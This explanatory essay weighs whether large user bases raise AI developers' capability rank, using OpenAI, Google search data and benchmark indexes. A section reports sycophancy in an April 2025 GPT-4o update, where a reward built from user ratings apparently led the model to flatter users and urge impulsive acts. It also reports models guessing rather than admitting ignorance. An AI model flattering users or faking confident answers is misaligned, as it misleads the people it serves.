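# User base size and capability rank across AI developers

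## The claim that more users make better models, and how to test it

Companies that build large AI models differ widely in how many people use them. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has hundreds of millions of weekly users. Google and Meta can offer an assistant to the billions of people who already use their search engine or social networks. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built models that competed with the best in the world while few members of the public used them.

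According to a popular theory, more users give a developer more data, which improves its model, and a better model attracts more users. This supposed cycle is called the data feedback loop, or "data flywheel". It depends on deployment data, which is whatever a developer records when people use its product, including prompts, conversations, ratings, edits and the outcomes of tasks.

If models improve only when large numbers of people use them, slow adoption will also slow capability, and no company can get far ahead in private. But a developer with few customers can reach the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day, if models can improve without many users. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra worried that companies would train almost entirely on internal use and simulated environments,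 then release something that products like ChatGPT had not prepared anyone for.

### What "AI as Normal Technology" claims

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist in that exchange, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI needs the outside world in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). They write that "innovation and diffusion happen in a feedback loop".

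Their main example is the self-driving car. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. This cycle took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar one in hours. The cars took longer because safety limited how much larger each round of road testing could be than the one before.

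This is a claim about products. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so their main thesis would hold even if a model with no users leapt ahead. Narayanan goes further in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. He writes that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", that learning from the internet is over, and that AI now "needs to learn by doing". The commentary *Lab vs. Life* interprets the essay as saying that models, as well as applications, will need feedback from real-world use in many domains. This claim about models is the one that a comparison of developers can test.

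Narayanan thinks a system can learn to handle unusual cases, but that the learning will often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra asked about training on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get. Narayanan answered that if skill from those settings carried over well to messier work, it would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis".

His more recent position gives users an even smaller role as a source of capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where they think it has not. Real-world feedback could still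 matter a great deal for open-ended work even if it turns out to matter little for passing tests.

### From a user to a better model

Deployment data can help a developer in several ways, and these differ in how many people they require.

A developer can learn what people want from a log of their prompts and write training examples to match, even if nobody rates an answer. A modest sample is enough to learn how common the frequent requests are. If a tenth of all prompts concern cooking, a random sample of a million will estimate that share to within a small fraction of a percentage point. A thousand times as many prompts would mostly help with requests so rare that they barely appeared in the first million.

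Ratings and edits carry more information per conversation. A thumbs-down, a request to try again or a rewritten paragraph shows that an answer fell short, and sometimes how. Developers can use these signals in post-training, which teaches a model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions and solve tasks. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. Vipra and Korinek (2023) identified this route in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* and noted OpenAI's statement that it may use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models.

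The outcome of a task can be a better training signal than a rating, which records whether somebody liked an answer, not whether it worked. When a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, the software's own tests pass or fail, and a program can turn that result into a training score, called a verifiable reward, without a human judge. The full record of the job, including the agent's steps, tool calls, errors and any human corrections, is called an agent trace. One trace from an afternoon's programming may hold more usable training material than many short chats about holiday plans.

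Users also expose failures that nobody thought to test for. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, "went off the rails" in long conversations, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay infers that its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the harm some people suffered from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, surprised most observers. Such failures show researchers which problems to work on, though fixing them may require no user data.

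Users also bring in revenue, which pays for research and computers. This revenue would help just as much if the developer deleted every conversation, so it is not part of the data feedback loop.

A developer does not necessarily get its users' data. Organisations may refuse to share sensitive material with an AI company, and privacy law may forbid it in fields such as health care. This weakens the loop most in professional work, where the records would be most valuable.

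### Three kinds of user base

Headlines use "users" for two different quantities. Chatbot users are the people who use a developer's AI assistant in a given week or month. Platform reach is the number of people who use any of the company's products, such as a social network or a search engine, whether or not they use its AI. Companies usually report either figure as monthly active users, the number of distinct people or accounts that used a product at least once in a month, which counts light and heavy users equally.

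Meta's user count is an example of how hard these figures can be to interpret. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) attributed the billion monthly users Meta reported for its assistant to the assistant's placement inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch could not tell how many of them had chosen to use it and how many had triggered it once by mistake. In Epoch's own survey of American voters, Meta AI lagged far behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

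A software engineer who runs coding agents all day counts as one monthly user but may produce more text than hundreds of casual visitors. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of the people who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it, while 18% had used it for technical tasks. Epoch AI remarked that the tests on which developers compete, in programming, advanced science and long autonomous tasks, seem far from what most people do with a chatbot. It also observed that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the mismatch may matter little to ordinary users. It is more of a problem for the data feedback loop, because even a billion requests for facts and recipes are weak training material for repairing software, which counts for much more in the rankings.

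### The Intelligence Index

A developer's capability rank is its position when developers are ordered by their best publicly available model's score on a stated test at a stated date. The most convenient test is the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tasks on models from all the main developers.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods, lists nine tests for version 5.0, in four categories that each count for a quarter of the score:

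- Knowledge work includes long office projects, the automation of business software and questions about lengthy documents.
- Coding includes FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks and rewards changes that the maintainer of a software project would accept.
- Science consists of 70 research tasks that an agent carries out on a computer and 40 hard problems from CritPt, a physics test.
- The general category has 3,000 factual questions, with separate credit for not inventing answers, and 1,000 questions from a revised version of the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam.

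The Index is mainly text and mainly English. It doesn't measure whether people enjoy talking to a model, or how well it handles pictures, speech or other languages, where a consumer product's data might help most. A developer could therefore learn a lot from its users without raising its Index score.

However, the score has become harder to game. Artificial Analysis (October 2026) said in its announcement of version 5 that 60% of the weight now comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot simply train on.

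Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are hard to compare over time because the firm adds harder tests as models improve and the old tests stop separating them. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with version 4.0. Artificial Analysis (June 2026) then dropped an instruction-following test that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis (September 2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the same reason. The test with the most weight in June, at 20% of the score, was no longer in the Index by the end of October.

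The top score was 60 on version 4.1 in June and 58 on version 5 in October, but this drop doesn't show that the best models got worse, because the two versions differ. Scores also depend on the grader. When Artificial Analysis (August 2026) changed the AI model that checks some of the answers, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, although Muse Spark itself had not changed. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between versions may reflect new tests as well as new models.

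Using ranks instead of scores only partly solves this, because a new set of tests can favour one developer's strengths over another's. With version 5, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model, which anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. Ranks also hide the size of the gaps between developers. On version 5, the best models of the top two developers were one point apart and those of the second and third were seven points apart, but each gap counts as one place. Scores can safely be compared within a single version, and for trends over time the firm now publishes a separate Progress Index on one continuous scale.

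### A simple model of the loop

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, wrote the data feedback loop down as an equation. Let D be a developer's stock of useful data and Q the amount of use, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Then D changes at the rate

ηQ − μD

The first term is new data. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the efficiency with which a developer turns raw records into good training material. The second term is loss. Old data gradually stops being useful as people's requests change, and μ (mu) is the rate at which that happens. The stock grows as long as gains exceed losses, and it settles where they balance, at

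D = ηQ/μ

An early lead in data therefore wears off unless the leader also keeps a lead in use. With μ at 0.5 a year, half of any head start is gone in about 17 months. Q is also only one of three quantities, so a developer can make up for a small audience with more use per person, a higher η, or data that stays fresh for longer.

In this hypothetical case, all the numbers are invented. Developer A runs a popular chatbot. Developer B sells a coding agent to professionals and has a hundredth as many users, but each yields a hundred times as much usable material as one of A's. For simplicity, the table counts tasks instead of tokens.

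| Hypothetical | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 5 million |
| Tasks per user per year | 200 | 4,000 |
| Share of tasks that leave a usable record | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Usable records gained per year (ηQ) | 50 million | 50 million |
| Rate of loss per year (μ) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stock at which gains and losses balance (ηQ/μ) | 100 million | 100 million |

A and B end up with equal stocks of useful records. B has fewer customers, but each does 20 times as many tasks, and those tasks are five times as likely to produce something worth training on. If B's records went stale twice as fast, perhaps because a stronger model no longer makes the mistakes they document, B's stock would settle at half of A's. Nobody outside the companies knows the real values of η and μ, so outsiders can't infer much about a company's stock from its user count.

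Zhang and Zhang go further and argue that above some critical value of η/μ, a small lead keeps growing until one firm has the whole market. They suggest remedies such as compulsory data sharing. Their argument for this forecast is shaky. Their condition for a self-reinforcing lead multiplies three things: the ratio of ηQ to μD, the sensitivity of customers to capability, and the productivity of data. But once D settles, ηQ equals μD, so the ratio is always one and η/μ drops out of the condition. With their own baseline numbers, the remaining product is about 1.58, well above the 0.6 at which a lead should start to reinforce itself, yet they present that baseline as the stable case. These problems don't affect the equation for D.

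Each additional batch of data also improves a model less than the one before. In their work on "data-enabled learning", the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright found that a firm's advantage from customer data depends on its learning curve, meaning how much each further batch improves the product. They also distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning about a single user, which improves it only for that person. For example, remembering someone's dietary needs helps a chatbot keep that customer but doesn't raise its benchmark scores.

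Suppose that a model's error rate is proportional to D to the power of −0.1, an exponent invented for illustration. Ten times the data then cuts errors by about 21%, and a hundred times the data by about 37%. A hundredfold lead in data therefore gives a modest advantage, which a rival with better methods or more computing power could cancel. Zhang and Zhang accept that returns diminish in this sense, but they assume that economic value rises faster than capability, which matters more for profits than for rank. They also treat data and computing power as complements, so extra data helps a developer little without the computing power to use it.

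Finding faults follows a similar curve. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has a better than 99% chance of turning up at least once in 50,000. A developer with 50 million conversations will see it about 5,000 times, mostly as repeats, so a very large user base is necessary only for finding very rare faults.

Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that network effects from user data existed but were "relatively minor" compared with the economies of scale in production, since training a leading model was very expensive and serving one more customer cost little. They were right to add "as of now", because they were judging the first generation of chatbots, before long agent traces became a common by-product of paid work.

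### Four explanations and what each predicts

If the developers with the most users turn out to have the best models, at least four explanations would fit, and only some of them involve learning from users.

If users drive capability, a large audience should come first and a high rank later. A developer that gains users should climb relative to rivals with similar resources, and one without users should stall below the frontier. A model on sale today learned from data that its developer collected months ago or earlier, so the relevant audience is the one the developer had before training. Users who arrived after the launch cannot have helped. A frontier model from a company with almost no users would be evidence against this explanation, and several such models would be stronger evidence.

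**Capability draws users** is the reverse explanation, in which a strong release comes first and users follow. Zhang and Zhang also include this effect in their model. With the sensitivity they assume, a developer with a 10% lead in capability gets about 27% more demand than a rival at the same price. Users may leave more slowly when a developer falls behind, because habit and placement inside popular apps keep them. A company that once led could therefore have a huge audience and a middling rank for some time.

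One possible explanation for the link between users and rank is that **money and compute drive both**. Rich companies can afford training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) and good researchers, as well as advertising and free products. If so, rank should follow spending on research and training, and the number of users should make no difference among developers with similar budgets. A small company with rich backers would do well. A giant platform could still do badly if it spent heavily on the wrong things, which makes this explanation harder to refute than it should be.

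Finally, **the kind of use may matter more than the number of users**. If so, a few million programmers can improve a model more than a billion people asking for facts, as in the hypothetical case of Developer B. The advantage should appear first in the skills that users exercise, so a company with a popular coding tool should gain on coding tests before it gains on general knowledge. A developer that acquires records of this kind of use should improve afterwards, even if its total number of users barely changes. But developers can also write checkable programming tasks themselves, without customers, and this could produce the same pattern. A high coding score therefore supports the explanation based on use only if there is some sign that the developer trained on its customers' work.

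## OpenAI: the largest chatbot audience and a place at or near the top

Of all the developers, OpenAI best fits the idea that having more users leads to more capable models. ChatGPT has more users than any other AI assistant, OpenAI's models have been first or close to first since 2023, and the company says it trains on its customers' conversations. If the data feedback loop works at the scale of a consumer product, OpenAI's models should show its effects.

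### From launch to more than a billion users

OpenAI was founded in 2015 but had no consumer product until it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to CTV News. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. It reached a billion in July 2026. OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users at its developer conference that September, according to a Serbian news report, *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026).

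The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, sooner after launch than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

The weekly and monthly figures are hard to reconcile. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 810 million monthly users in November 2025, The Information reported. That is barely more than the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had announced a month earlier, although a monthly count should be clearly larger. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI acknowledges double counting in its research, since one person may have several accounts, devices or cookies. But even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 900 million people would remain.

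The share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to over 70% in June 2025, PPC Land reports. The figures come from a study published in September 2025, in which OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations.

### OpenAI's place in the rankings

The Intelligence Index has changed too often to track OpenAI's position back to 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks and covers models released since the start of that year. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. No later model has led for as long as 100 days.

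The decline is less steep than it sounds because OpenAI's models have often overtaken one another. For example, o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it to o1 in December. Together the two led for 194 days in a row.

The leading developers' scores on the Intelligence Index have been close in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 began the year in first place with 50 points, one ahead of Anthropic's best model and two ahead of Google's, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Anthropic took the lead in February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and OpenAI regained it in April by three points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). By mid-July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was second, with three developers' best models within three points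 of one another, judging by the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

OpenAI tied Anthropic for the lead in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In November its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

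| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI model | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | no figure | GPT-4 | 1st (Epoch) |
| February 2025 | 400 million | o1 | 1st (Epoch) |
| July 2025 | 700 million | o3-pro | 1st (Epoch) |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | GPT-5 | 1st (Epoch) |
| February 2026 | 900 million | GPT-5.2 | behind Claude Opus 4.6 (Intelligence Index) |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2nd (Intelligence Index) |
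| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | GPT-6 Astra | joint 1st (Intelligence Index) |
| November 2026 | about 1.2 billion | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd (Intelligence Index) |

OpenAI's weekly audience tripled between February 2025 and September 2026, but its capability lead did not grow. OpenAI appears to slip from first place to second partly because the table switches indexes halfway down. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's index had GPT-6 Astra in first place, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 2026, the margins were thin on both indexes. A ranking can't rule out that OpenAI would have fallen further behind without its users. Judging whether that is likely requires looking at how OpenAI uses their data.

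### InstructGPT: customers' prompts, paid workers' answers

OpenAI was learning from customers before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3, its main language model at the time, had been trained to continue text and often failed to do what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better.

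Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models and where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out the prompts that customers' own products sent to its models. It hired 40 contractors, called labellers, and trained the model in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some of which the labellers had made up themselves.
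2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt and labellers ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, with no labeller involved. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards higher scores.

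OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from customers and judgements from paid workers. It accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer, so as few as 155 customers could have supplied all the prompts used in the third step of training.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's in tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the text supplied.

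Realistic prompts seem to have mattered, because academic exercises were a poor guide to what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks and tested them on customers' prompts. Both did worse than a version that had been through only the first of the three steps and had not been trained on rankings.

But this gain was in usefulness, which labellers judged on the kind of prompt the model had trained for. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training back in. A developer's rank depends on public tests, so the experiment that best shows the value of customers' prompts gives little reason to think that those prompts raise a developer's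 rank.

### What OpenAI does with conversations now

ChatGPT gave OpenAI far more prompts than the Playground had and let people rate the answers. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. People can also open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI doesn't use for training. The company says it takes steps to reduce personal information in the data before training.

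By default, OpenAI trains on what consumers send but not on what businesses send through its business versions of ChatGPT or through the API (the connection that lets other companies' software call its models), unless they choose to share it. OpenAI reported 2.5 million business customers in September 2026, and by default it gets no training material from them. A programmer who uses a personal ChatGPT account for work falls under the consumer rules, so OpenAI does get some professional material.

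OpenAI doesn't say how many people opt out, or what fraction of the remaining conversations it uses. The 1.2 billion weekly users are therefore an upper limit on the number of people who supply training data, and the true number could be much smaller.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public evidence of what happens when OpenAI trains on its users' ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The version released on 24 and 25 April 2025 was sycophantic and flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

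OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each one, it trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards, including for correctness, safety, and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data.

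Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| Hypothetical | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
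| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total if thumbs count for 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Total if thumbs count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

At a weight of 20%, training favours candour, but above 40% it favours flattery on every prompt where the same pattern holds. This can happen even if nobody at OpenAI wants a flattering model. The thumbs-up is usually a useful signal, because people tend to dislike bad answers. But they also like agreement, and reinforcement learning will exploit any consistent difference in the score.

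More ratings from a larger audience reduce random error, so the developer learns more precisely what people like, but they don't narrow the gap between approval and quality. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer will also have trouble judging whether the reply is right.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave the model, which had been trained to win approval, to a small number of users and measured their approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users, who liked it.

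The problem was obvious within two days of the update reaching everyone. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat faults of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. The mass audience helped OpenAI by exposing a fault that its staff had missed, although users' ratings had probably made the fault worse.

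OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report an experiment that removed the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while keeping the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That makes the ratings the most likely cause, though how much of the change in the model's manner they caused is unknown. The episode shows that a developer can change a model's manner a great deal without making it more capable.

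### Which came first

GPT-4 took first place about three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, so conversations with ChatGPT could have affected at most the last stage of GPT-4's training. Epoch's index cannot show who led before the launch, but OpenAI clearly had the means to build the world's best model before OpenAI could have learned much from a mass audience.

OpenAI's next big advance also owed little to a growing audience. The version of GPT-4o that it released in November 2024 scores 129 on Epoch's index, while o1, released four weeks later, scores 143. That gap is as wide as the one between o1 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released almost 15 months after o1. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasoned at length before answering, which it learned to do largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in subjects such as mathematics and code. OpenAI has not published everything that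 went into o1, so chat logs may have played some part, but they can't account for the gap because OpenAI had access to the same conversations for both models.

The other half of the loop, in which a better model attracts more users, also failed at least once. GPT-5 took first place on Epoch's index in August 2025. Growth in ChatGPT's audience then slowed that autumn, after a user backlash against GPT-5 and as competition increased, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's monthly users rose only about 5% between August and November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" and delayed other projects to concentrate on ChatGPT.

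### Where OpenAI's models are strong

OpenAI's models are mostly strongest at tasks other than the ones people use ChatGPT for, which suggests that everyday conversations are not what raises the company's rank. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis, in October GPT-6 Astra beat the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 72% to 61% on research-level physics problems, which few ChatGPT users probably ask about, and by 63% to 59% on scientific research tasks.

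Looking up facts is a much more common request, and here OpenAI's record is mixed. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question. It reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra and rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even with an enormous audience asking factual questions, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely admitted that it lacked an answer. That would be unsurprising if people tend to reward confident answers they cannot check.

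One result does fit the idea of learning from approval. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first for the presentation of long office projects, although newer models did better overall. Ordinary users can recognise and reward good presentation, but paid graders can too, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT's users were responsible.

### OpenAI's claim about general capability

OpenAI's policy says that content users share makes its models more accurate on people's specific problems and "also helps improve their general capabilities and safety". When ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users, the company wrote, "As usage scales, the product improves in ways people feel immediately" (Malik, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*). The first improvements it listed were faster responses, higher reliability and stronger safety. Faster responses come from engineering and more computers, and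 would not raise a benchmark score.

OpenAI gives no measurement to support the claim about general capability. InstructGPT is evidence that training on customers' prompts makes a model more useful. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that ratings change a model's behaviour and that a large audience finds faults quickly. The claim could still be true, for example if OpenAI uses thumbs-down ratings to find the subjects in which a model is weak and writes new training problems in those subjects.

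ChatGPT's audience also helps OpenAI by bringing in revenue, regardless of what happens to users' data. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, twice as many as in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

OpenAI would have to train the same model twice to separate these effects, once with its customers' conversations and once without, and give both versions the same tests. Outsiders cannot run that experiment. Comparing customers who opt out of sharing their conversations with those who don't would not help, because both groups get the same model.

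## Google: heavy use of search, and a rank that fell as Gemini grew

Google already had billions of users when chatbots became popular, while OpenAI had to build an audience for its chatbot. Google had also spent two decades learning from what its users typed and clicked in search, the product for which researchers have the best evidence that user data matters. If the same data made language models better, Google should have had the best model from the start.

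### How clicks improve search results

A search engine copies web pages into a database called an index, picks out the pages that match a query and orders them, partly by using data on past clicks. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and open the third, the third is probably the better answer, and the engine can move it up. It can also use how long people stay on a page before coming back to try another.

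Much of what outsiders know about Google's use of this data comes from an antitrust case, United States v. Google. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies describes Navboost, a Google system that records which results people clicked for each query. One witness called it "just a giant table". It holds 13 months of clicks, as many as Microsoft's Bing would collect in more than 17 years. Google also uses queries to decide which pages to copy into its index and how often to refresh them.

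In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default, and these contracts covered about half of all queries. The court found that the contracts kept rivals from collecting the data they needed to compete. Google's results improved and drew more users, while smaller engines received too few queries to improve and had trouble keeping their users. The court examined this data feedback loop using internal documents and sworn testimony.

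Even at Google, though, better methods have partly replaced data volume. Google trained a newer ranking model, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ones. RankEmbed produced better results and helped most with unusual queries, for which Google has the fewest clicks to learn from.

### Why rare queries depend on volume

Even a small search engine gets plenty of clicks to learn from on a common query such as "weather Berlin", but it may have none for a question about a particular fault in a particular model of dishwasher. Together, such rare queries make up a large share of searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found that 38.7% of searches on Bing over a year were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

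Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, directly tested how the volume of user data affects result quality at Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had, without changing its algorithm or index. The researchers then paid people to rate the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without telling them which search engine had produced the results.

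| Queries by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Were ratings still rising at 100% of the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | No |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | No |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | No |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes |

For the three most popular query groups, result quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. For the two rarest groups, which made up 74% of traffic, quality was still improving when Cliqz used all of it. The raters also judged results from Google and Bing. All three engines did about equally well on popular queries, but on rare ones Google's ratings fell slightly and Cliqz's fell a lot.

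The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for rare queries because of how the researchers reduced the data. They multiplied each click count by the share of data they wanted to keep, then rounded down. A link with one recorded click therefore vanished at every level below 100%. With half as much data, Cliqz would actually have kept about half of those links. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because a search engine with less data would also have a worse algorithm. These errors work in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which is larger.

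Allcott and colleagues estimated the shape of the curve from Bing's own records. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen for a year and followed them for the next year as searches accumulated. Their measure of quality was the share of searches in which somebody clicked the top result. People's interest in a topic changes over time, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a change in the top result. They fitted this equation:

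r = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here r is the share of searches that lead to a click on the top result, and n is the number of earlier searches for the same query. The constants are α (alpha), the starting share; β (beta), the value of extra data; and θ (theta), which controls how quickly that value declines. At θ = 1 the curve is a logarithm, so each doubling of n adds the same amount to r. The estimates were α = 0.1811, β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.9458, so the estimated curve is close to a logarithm.

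With those values, the first hundred searches for a query raise the click rate by about 2.9 percentage points, while a hundred more searches for a query that already has 10,000 raise it by about 0.01 points. Volume therefore matters a lot for rare queries, because a larger audience moves many of them out of the range where an engine has almost no data to learn from.

The total gain is still modest for an already large engine. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work because it requires strong assumptions, including that extra data affects clicks only by changing which results appear and their order. The estimate does not contradict the Cliqz result, since Bing has far more users than Cliqz had and has already made most of the easy improvements.

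### Do better results bring more users?

The data feedback loop also requires users to notice quality and move towards it. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. At the start, 96% of them used Google for most searches. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three treatments:

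- Some had to choose a default search engine, with help to set it up. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing.
- Others could earn money by switching for two weeks, after which they had to choose again. At $10, 58% of Google users switched to Bing, and a third of those who switched decided to keep it.
- A third group could earn $10 by switching for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Of the Google users, 81% accepted. Two months later, Bing still had 46% of the searches made by those who had accepted.

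Many people in the third group had no strong view about quality. Among those who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to.

The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid to try it. These people rated Bing's links as less relevant, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

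Allcott and colleagues used these results to model the American desktop search market. In the model, forcing Google to share its data left Google's share at 88.9%, unchanged after rounding, because the extra data improved Bing only slightly and users barely responded. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking everyone to choose a search engine cut Google's share by about 15 points. The model implies that most of Google's users stay because of preference, habit and lack of experience with the alternative, and that the data feedback loop adds little.

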